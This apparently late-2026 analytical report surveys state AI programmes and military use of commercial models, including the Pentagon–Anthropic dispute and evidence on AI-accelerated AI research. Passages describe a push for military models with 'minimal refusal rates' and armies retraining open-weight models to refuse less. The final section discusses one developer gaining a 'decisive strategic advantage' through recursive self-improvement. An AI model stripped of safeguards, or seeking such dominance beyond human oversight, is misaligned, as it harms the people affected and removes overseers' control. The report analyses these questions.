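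India's government mainly pays private firms to supply AI for public use, an approach called outsourced provision. Its IndiaAI programme lets start-ups rent chips at a subsidised price, and in 2025 the government chose one of these start-ups, Sarvam AI, to build a large language model for India. Outsourcing is quick because the firms already have the skills. But Sitaraman and Parek warn that government contracts can strengthen companies that already dominate the market, and that a government that never builds anything may lose the knowledge it needs to buy well. India's preference for start-ups makes it less likely that its contracts will strengthen dominant companies, though Sarvam still trains its models on Nvidia chips.

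Canada relies on networked collaboration, in which the state funds research and universities and nonprofit institutes decide what to study. Institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto train researchers and advise businesses and public bodies. New York State has a similar arrangement in Empire AI, a computing centre shared by several universities. The state put the centre in Buffalo, which has plenty of hydroelectric power, and the location spreads some of the economic benefit beyond New York City. Such networks are easy to start and can support work with no obvious route to profit, but they need a lot of steady funding to compete with companies for staff.

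A public option is AI that a government creates and runs itself, alongside what companies sell. Singapore's national programme, AI Singapore, has released a family of models called SEA-LION for South-East Asian languages. It trained the early models from scratch, but later versions build on open-weight models from Meta, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore can keep the finished models whatever other developers do, but it can only keep improving them this way if those developers continue to release better models. Switzerland's Apertus is more independent in this respect because its developers trained it from scratch.

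### China's state and its private laboratories

In state-corporate fusion, a government steers the industry through investment funds, companies it owns or influences, and favourable regulation. China is the most important example and has gone further than any other country towards building AI that does not depend on American companies.

Companies design China's best-known models, and the state shapes the conditions in which they work. DeepSeek, whose open-weight reasoning model alarmed American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is a listed company. The state's 2017 national plan set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A state-backed fund set up in 2024 has about $47 billion to invest in the chip industry. State bodies hold small stakes, with special rights, in subsidiaries of some large technology companies. Since 2023, developers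 of public chatbots have had to follow rules on political content.

Sitaraman and Parek describe a Chinese government programme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", that puts data centres in the country's thinly populated west so that the benefits of AI do not all go to the large eastern cities.

China's developers have their own leadership, customers and rules, but they build much the same technology as American developers, large transformers that need a lot of compute. That degree of independence is enough for competitive coexistence, since people in many countries use Chinese open-weight models for real work.

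Other governments would find China's approach hard to copy. Before modern language models existed, China already had huge internet companies and a home market of more than a billion people that was largely closed to Google and Facebook. A smaller country can set up a state investment fund fairly quickly, but it may have no internet company on the scale of Alibaba to invest in.

### The European Future AI Initiative

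On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris with the European Commission. The initiative will combine public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French presidency's announcement (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026).

EFAI will be a nonprofit research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports more than €1 billion in total initial funding and says work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. The seven participating countries still have to settle exactly what each will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*.

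The only available figure for EFAI's computing time is 100 million GPU hours a year. It comes from Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French news article, so it could be wrong. If it is right, EFAI will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously, roughly the size of the Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus. A year's computing time could train the larger Apertus model about 16 times. This is far more than academics who are used to four GPUs have, but far less than xAI's Colossus data centre, which already had about 200,000 chips in 2025.

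Le Fil IA reports that EFAI will use this money to study new architectures, such as models of the physical world, rather than to copy today's frontier models. EFAI seems to continue an older plan, the European Frontier AI Initiative. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed that plan's early priorities as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), AI agents, physical AI and world models. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Brussels think tank CFG expected France, Germany and the Commission to launch the plan in the first quarter of 2026. If EFAI is the same project, five more countries have joined and it is most of a year behind that schedule.

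Studying new designs is a sensible use of €1 billion, which is a small sum in a contest to build the largest transformer. Researchers can test many new ideas on small models first, and EFAI can wait longer for results than most companies can. But Japan's Fifth Generation project took a similar approach and did not succeed.

Even if EFAI succeeded, Europe might not gain a lead over American companies. EFAI plans to do open research, so those companies could read about a good idea as soon as it was published and try it on many more chips. Europe would still gain trained researchers and knowledge that nobody could withhold from it.

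### Gigafactories

The EU is also trying to expand computing capacity. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running models. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a €30 billion call with only about €1 billion committed. But *Digitale Souveränität*, a German news agency report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, says just under €10 billion in subsidies is available.

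Both figures may be right, because a government can set money aside long before committing it to a particular bidder. On either figure, at least two-thirds of the €30 billion would have to come from other sources, mainly companies. Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns the Lidl supermarkets, are among those competing.

Companies that put up most of the money for subsidised data centres will want to earn it back. Unless the subsidies come with conditions, these companies may rent their chips to whoever pays most, possibly including American AI developers. A data centre in Europe is still useful because European law applies there and a foreign government cannot easily seize the machines, but somebody has to build a model to run in it.

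The EU has a separate programme for industry. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 member states want to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI technology.

### What a frontier project might cost

Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks sums like these are far too small to make anyone independent. In *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), he estimates that it would cost a group of "middle powers" (countries with large economies other than the United States and China) about $500 billion over four years to create their own frontier developer, assuming they used the method already known to work.

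| What the money would buy | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, and data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to limit public opposition, such as electricity subsidies and payments to regions with data centres | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| About half of the middle powers' existing AI industry | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers to use until the data centres open | $25 billion |
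| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help with programming at the start | $3 billion |

These total between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be off by a lot.

The data centres would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, about as much power as five or six large nuclear reactors produce. His estimate implies a cost of $50–55 billion per gigawatt. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put this cost at $50–60 billion, so the estimate for the data centres, the largest item on the list, looks reasonable.

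Some of Leicht's smaller figures are less consistent. He wants about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, which comes to at most $4.8 billion over four years, but he budgets $10 billion. His $3 billion for electricity is probably too low. At $60 per megawatt-hour, running 5.5 gigawatts for a year costs about $2.9 billion, so his figure covers only about one year at full power. But correcting either figure would change the total by no more than about 2 per cent.

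The number of chips matters much more. Leicht bases the figure of 3 million on what one major American developer already plans to install, but accepts that American developers will buy more. Sutton's point about sunk costs applies here, because if they double their plans, 3 million chips may no longer be enough to reach the frontier.

People often cite Chinese models whose training reportedly cost a few million dollars as evidence that frontier AI could be built for much less. Leicht replies that such figures cover only the final training run. A frontier developer also needs compute for experiments, for the later stages of training, and for the AI agents that now write much of its code. But his project would have few customers in its early years, so it would need less compute than an American company to answer their questions.

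He thinks the project could produce a basic model within months of opening its first large data centres, and a frontier model about two years after launch. It would then have to find customers. With little income to reinvest at first, it would probably need subsidies for years, so $500 billion may cover only the initial cost.

### How the European plans compare

Leicht would pay the project's founding group of about seven people $2.5 billion in total, more than twice EFAI's total announced funding. He notes that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent computing. At that rate, EFAI's €1 billion would last about a month.

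If all the hoped-for money arrived, EFAI, the gigafactories and the industrial programme would together come to about €41 billion, around a tenth of Leicht's estimate. The Commission first described the gigafactories in 2025 as having about 100,000 advanced chips each. Seven of that size would hold about 700,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks one frontier developer needs, and many users would share them.

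EFAI has a different aim, so it would be unfair to call it a failure on these grounds. But the comparison shows that the EU has not yet paid for an independent frontier developer, despite what its leaders say about sovereignty.

Leicht doubts that a middle course is worthwhile. One option would be a "fast follower", a developer that deliberately stays a few months behind the frontier, as he thinks Mistral and several Chinese companies do. If the United States kept its best models to itself, followers could not distil them or see what to imitate. If it kept selling access, buying American models would be cheaper than building weaker ones.

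This argument overlooks the possibility that access to American models might be good most of the time but occasionally fail. A tax office that loses its usual model for a month needs a replacement that week, and one that is six months out of date would probably be good enough. Leicht accepts that followers have some uses, such as weakening American companies' bargaining power and letting firms train models on private data. His objection is more persuasive for work that requires the best model, such as defending a power grid against an attacker who has a frontier model.

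He does not expect anyone to carry out the $500 billion plan. He would rather see middle powers negotiate access to American AI, attract American investment and get better at using the technology. He says some people will read his essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea is unrealistic.

### An Airbus for AI

Several groups think that middle powers could do much more by working together. Some call for an "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft manufacturer that European governments created to compete with American companies. A blueprint from Oxford also favours a pooled effort. So does Project Tapestry, which is run by the AI Alliance, an association of companies and research institutions that IBM and Meta launched in 2023.

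The basic economic case for countries sharing a model is strong. Training a model is a fixed cost, and seven countries can use the same model almost as easily as one country can. If each country trains its own, they pay for the same work seven times and probably end up with weaker models.

Airbus is a mixed precedent for state-backed AI, because sustained public support produced a real competitor to Boeing, but slowly. France and West Germany set up Airbus in 1970. Its first airliner, the A300, entered service in 1974 but sold poorly for several years. Governments kept lending the company money for new designs, and in 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time.

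But Airbus had time to catch up, because airlines keep buying a good aircraft design for decades, while an AI model can be out of date within a year. Airbus also started with firms that already knew how to build aircraft. Leicht thinks that companies such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere have fallen too far behind to form the core of a frontier project, and would buy them mainly for their staff, data and technology.

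Keeping the partners together could be harder still. Each government would want jobs and data centres at home, and the United States could offer one member a better deal to leave. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would be reliable members because they depend so much on American protection. He does borrow one idea from Airbus, that governments should own the developer in return for taking the early risks. A country that left early would lose its stake, which might persuade some wavering members to stay.

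### Enough capacity to switch

Writers at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, think a country should pursue the more modest aim of keeping enough capacity of its own to choose among suppliers.

A government would need some data centres that it controls, staff who can test models, and contracts that let it take its data elsewhere. None of this requires a frontier model, and even a fairly small country could afford it. It would also address the concern that governments may outsource so much that they no longer understand what they are buying.

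A choice of companies is less useful if they all answer to the same government. A country could have contracts with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and still lose access to all three because of one decision in Washington. It would then have to rely on open-weight models, including Chinese ones that it might not trust, or on models built at home. The Brookings approach therefore works only if somebody keeps developing good alternatives. This is probably the best argument for public spending on models like Apertus, even if they never reach the frontier.

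### The chips are still American

A state that switches AI models still depends on American-designed chips. Stan points out that the EU's gigafactories would use them too. Germany's JUPITER, Finland's LUMI and Italy's Leonardo, three of Europe's largest public supercomputers, all run on processors from Nvidia or AMD.

Leicht's project would be especially exposed, because it would need 3 million of these chips and the US government could block their export. He suggests that the middle powers could threaten to retaliate. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. If the middle powers threatened to withhold these machines and memory, Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby Washington on their behalf.

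This might work, but Leicht admits it is a gamble. South Korea may not join, and without it the coalition would lose its control over memory chips. ASML also makes important parts of its machines in California, so the United States could retaliate. If ASML ended new sales, chip factories that already have its machines would keep running at first, although they would eventually need parts and repairs.

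China is trying to solve the problem by making its own chips. Huawei designs them, but Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which makes it harder to produce good chips in large numbers. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025 and had to go back to Nvidia's. According to Leicht, American officials have hesitated to restrict chip sales to China because restrictions would encourage it to develop its own chip industry faster. He thinks the United States could end up treating its allies more strictly than its main rival, because the middle powers are not close to replacing Nvidia.

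Airbus has depended on American suppliers in a similar way. Its first A300s had General Electric engines, and it still became a serious competitor. But using American parts gave the US government some control over which customers Airbus could supply. In 2018 the government revoked the licences Airbus needed to deliver aircraft to Iran.

A ban on new chips would at least take effect more slowly than a ban on a model. An American company can cut off access to its model within hours, but chips already in a European data centre would keep working for years, as would any open-weight models running on them. A government can therefore protect its everyday services from a foreign shutdown at a fairly modest cost. To stay at the frontier, it would have to keep buying new chips, and for now it needs the United States to keep selling them.

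## Do militaries develop AI separately or draw on commercial models?

The US military relies on companies such as OpenAI and Google for its general-purpose models, even though it has more money than any other military. Militaries have stronger reasons than most public bodies to want their own AI, because they work with secrets and cannot risk a supplier cutting them off during a war.

### How the military became a customer

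During the Cold War, new technology often passed from the military to civilians. The US Defense Department paid for much of the early research on AI, and the internet and GPS also began as military projects. After the Cold War, American defence spending fell, the defence industry merged into a few large firms, and commercial companies took over the most advanced work, as Chatham House, a London research institute, explains. Since the 2010s, American governments have been trying to bring that work back into the armed forces.

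The Pentagon is now a fairly small customer by the technology industry's standards. Chatham House cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. The biggest American cloud companies invested more than five times that amount in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025 alone.

Many of these companies used to be wary of military work. In 2018 Google cut back its role in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up the use of AI, after thousands of employees signed a letter of protest. According to the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, Meta offered its Llama models to US national security agencies that November, and Google ended its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025.

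In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes with uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Each contract was worth up to $200 million, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents.

### Weapons are different

Armed forces still get most of the AI inside weapons and sensors from specialist defence firms that build to military requirements. Some of it is much older than ChatGPT. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile on its own. In 2024 the US Air Force chose two defence companies, Anduril and General Atomics, to build drones that will fly alongside its fighter jets.

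Militaries have practical reasons to develop AI for weapons separately. A drone may have to keep working after the enemy has jammed its radio, so its software has to fit on a small chip and react in a fraction of a second, whereas frontier models run in data centres. Weapons designers also need radar and infrared recordings that an ordinary AI company does not have.

Investors are putting more money into these specialist firms. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Chatham House puts all private defence investment that year at over $48 billion. These sums are large for the defence industry, but the start-ups raised slightly less than Amazon alone had committed to Anthropic by the end of 2024.

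Militaries use commercial models for tasks that are more like office work, although some are closely tied to combat. The US military has used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a secure website that gives its three million staff access to commercial models.

### Two limits on Claude

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models, called Claude, on the US government's classified networks. It would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

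Anthropic's chief executive explained the limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei said current AI was too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he did not object to such weapons in principle. He also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, neither limit had stopped the military from using Claude more widely.

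The Pentagon held that the military should decide how to use its software, within the law. Otherwise, a company's private rules could restrict an operation that Congress and the courts would allow. Thayer (2026) defends this view for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company can decline the government's business but creates uncertainty for commanders if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

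On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the government had previously reserved this label for foreign adversaries. He added that officials had also threatened to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to remove its limits, which would make sense only if they considered Claude essential.

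### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal for classified work the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes". The contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.

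OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because it runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters, keeps its engineers involved, and does not supply models that could run on board a weapon. It also says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when they signed it. These are real protections if they work as described, but outsiders cannot check most of them.

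The Pentagon had wanted fewer restrictions. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI agrees that the Pentagon proposed this clause, but says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. It is still unclear how officials came to release a draft as a final contract.

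### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered the military to give up Claude. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir, a data analysis company, supplies Maven's software, which was reportedly still running Claude when the war began.

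One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Fox News reports that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and said that humans make the final decisions.

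Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school. A company that wants to limit military use of its model may not be able to tell whether the customer is keeping to the agreement once the model is inside another firm's product on a secret network.

### The court cases

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts heard the company's challenges. They reached opposite conclusions.

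Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim". Lin struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order by Hegseth barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

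In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge in the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

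The government has a fair point that ending its direct purchases of Claude would not be enough, because contractors build other companies' models into what they sell. That is a reason to keep Claude out of military systems, but not to stop contractors from using it for unrelated civilian work. The worry about unpredictable models also applies to every frontier developer, including those that replaced Anthropic.

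On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

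Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still went public in November, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Its 2025 Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million. A smaller company that depended on military sales might not have survived the same treatment.

### More suppliers instead of a military model

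The Pentagon responded to the dispute by adding commercial suppliers rather than building its own model. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company supplied it, and that the department would now use several. In August 2026 it added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

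Replacing Claude took longer than the six months Trump had allowed, which ended in late August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had switched "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

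Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil did not allow staff to build agents or connect a model to their email. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a military needs to let its staff use a frontier model properly as well as buy one.

### Open weights in the Chinese military

The Chinese military can avoid some of these arguments by using open-weight models. Chatham House reports that the military has based some of its experiments with autonomous drones on DeepSeek's models and is introducing the models more widely. The evidence is thin, since Chatham House gives the subject only a sentence and experiments are not the same as regular use.

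An army that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to refuse fewer requests, and the developer cannot see what the army does with it. But like other users of open weights, the army depends on someone else for the next version.

Chinese companies probably have less freedom than American ones to refuse military work. Under a policy called civil–military fusion, the state expects private firms to help modernise the armed forces. The US military could also run open-weight models, and Meta has offered it Llama. But the best open-weight models are now Chinese, and the Pentagon is unlikely to trust them with secret work.

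### Will military demand change the companies?

Some critics expect military demand to pull AI companies onto a military path. The policy changes at OpenAI, Meta and Google support this view, as does the Pentagon's request for models that rarely refuse. Chatham House warns that companies and governments could come to depend on each other so much that both feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush out harmful systems. That would threaten safe coexistence even if the companies kept competing.

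Money alone seems unlikely to have this effect, because contracts of $200 million are small compared with what the leading companies earn and spend elsewhere. Government pressure could do more. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the appeals court's ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the ruling stands, other companies may decide that limits on military use are not worth the risk.

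However, Chatham House notes that a company that works closely with a coercive government may lose foreign customers' trust. So far, military demand has changed companies' rules much more than their technology. The companies still build general-purpose models for everyone and adapt them for the armed forces.

### Will armies build their own models?

The opposite prediction is that militaries will tire of suppliers' conditions and build their own models. There are a few signs of this. In 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. No company could sell the unit a model trained on those conversations.

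But a model for one specialised job costs far less than a frontier model. Leicht estimates that a new frontier developer would need $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. That is about an eighth of the US military budget, so the Pentagon could afford one if it cut a lot of other spending. It is also more than a quarter of the €381 billion that EU countries together spent on defence in 2025, so no single European army could afford one.

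*Engines of Power*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, gives another reason to doubt that armies will develop AI separately. It uses the history of electricity to study how general-purpose technologies, those used throughout the economy, affect military power. The effects are broad and slow, and they favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. An army that built its own general-purpose models would lose much of that advantage. Electricity is only one case, though, and language models reached military planners within a few years of ChatGPT.

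Militaries therefore develop their own AI for weapons and sensors but mostly use commercial models for everything else. The Pentagon could replace Claude because three other American companies had models that were good enough. If one developer pulled far ahead, the military would have to accept its conditions, use a worse model, or try to take control of the company.

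## Could one developer move so fast that the other paths cease to matter?

Some researchers think that one developer could soon pull so far ahead that customers like the Pentagon would have no comparable alternative. AI now does part of the work of building better AI, and the company with the best AI presumably gets the most help from it.

### The argument

The case for a runaway lead has four steps:

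1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The leading developer gains most from this, because it has the best models, including some it has not released, and the most compute to run them on.
3. Its lead grows faster than rivals can copy its work.
4. The lead becomes decisive, so that no rival can compete with the leader economically or resist it militarily.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let a developer dominate the world.

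The argument depends mostly on the claim that the leading developer's lead grows. If AI made every company's researchers twice as fast, no company would pull further ahead of the others. Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore necessary for the argument but far from sufficient.

### What METR found at Anthropic

A small team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

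METR's estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

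Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If a few figures and descriptions could help rivals, part of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge that can leak to them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The faster trend becomes clear once the chart includes unreleased models.

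Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. The public version of an August document said that AI was not yet speeding up the company's research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

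Epoch AI offers another explanation for faster progress across the industry. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have improved two to three times as fast as other models on three combined measures of ability, though a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Companies began releasing reasoning models in late 2024, partway through METR's baseline period, so some of the speed-up at Anthropic may come from a method that all its competitors also use. That method probably doesn't explain the whole speed-up, because if it did, the pace should have picked up well before October 2025.

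Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company has also begun to measure how much of its research AI does. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI had done. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26 per cent of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

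Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious weakness. But if the ratings were too generous in August, they were probably too generous in February as well, so the rise in the ratings is more convincing than their level.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

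Suppose larger training runs and better methods each account for half of normal progress. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, total progress can double only if the contribution from better methods triples, from 0.5 to 1.5. Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of researchers' labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour.

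Cotra's range is about four to nine times. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the current requirement to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra stresses that the calculation is very uncertain, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. METR's finding on training compute does not rule this out. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress on methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling progress then takes about 7.4 times as much labour if experimental compute stays the same, but about 4.2 times as much if it doubles. Allowing for extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the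 speed-up below half.

Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing how much compute Anthropic's researchers use. If Tadepalli is right, AI is less capable of improving itself than METR's figure implies. But a university whose researchers have four GPUs each would then need more chips as well as better AI to get the same speed-up.

### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its predictions five days after METR published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would choose AI researchers without any humans over the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance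 that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

This was a sharp change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had barely moved their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent. The group had earlier overestimated the speed of progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent.

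They deserve credit for publishing these comparisons. But METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the new forecast, so the two are not independent. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3. If it were, the forecast would lose much of its support.

### Google's different account

Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on the new model. AI had automated some parts of the research, but according to the news site Decrypt, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Decrypt also reported that Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

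Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression the following month. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. AI may have become more useful within a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant that it helped with individual tasks without yet shortening the whole process. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment of this question.

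Google's position in the rankings is evidence against a runaway lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. If the three companies had been level in October 2025 and only Anthropic had then doubled its pace, a year later it would have led by a full year of progress at the old pace. Its public models show no such lead, though the other companies may have sped up too, Anthropic may have started behind them, or its lead may be in models it hasn't released.

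### How followers keep up

Open-weight developers are close behind as well, though how close depends on the test. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model about six to seven months behind the top closed models. On a broader index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 in October, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November.

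These comparisons use models that the public can try. If the leaders keep much better ones for their own research, followers are further behind than the rankings suggest.

Falling costs help the customers of developers that trail the leader. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or about 3.6-fold in six months. On one test of advanced science, the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. But the leader's costs fall too, so cheaper AI does not necessarily narrow the gap between the leader and the rest.

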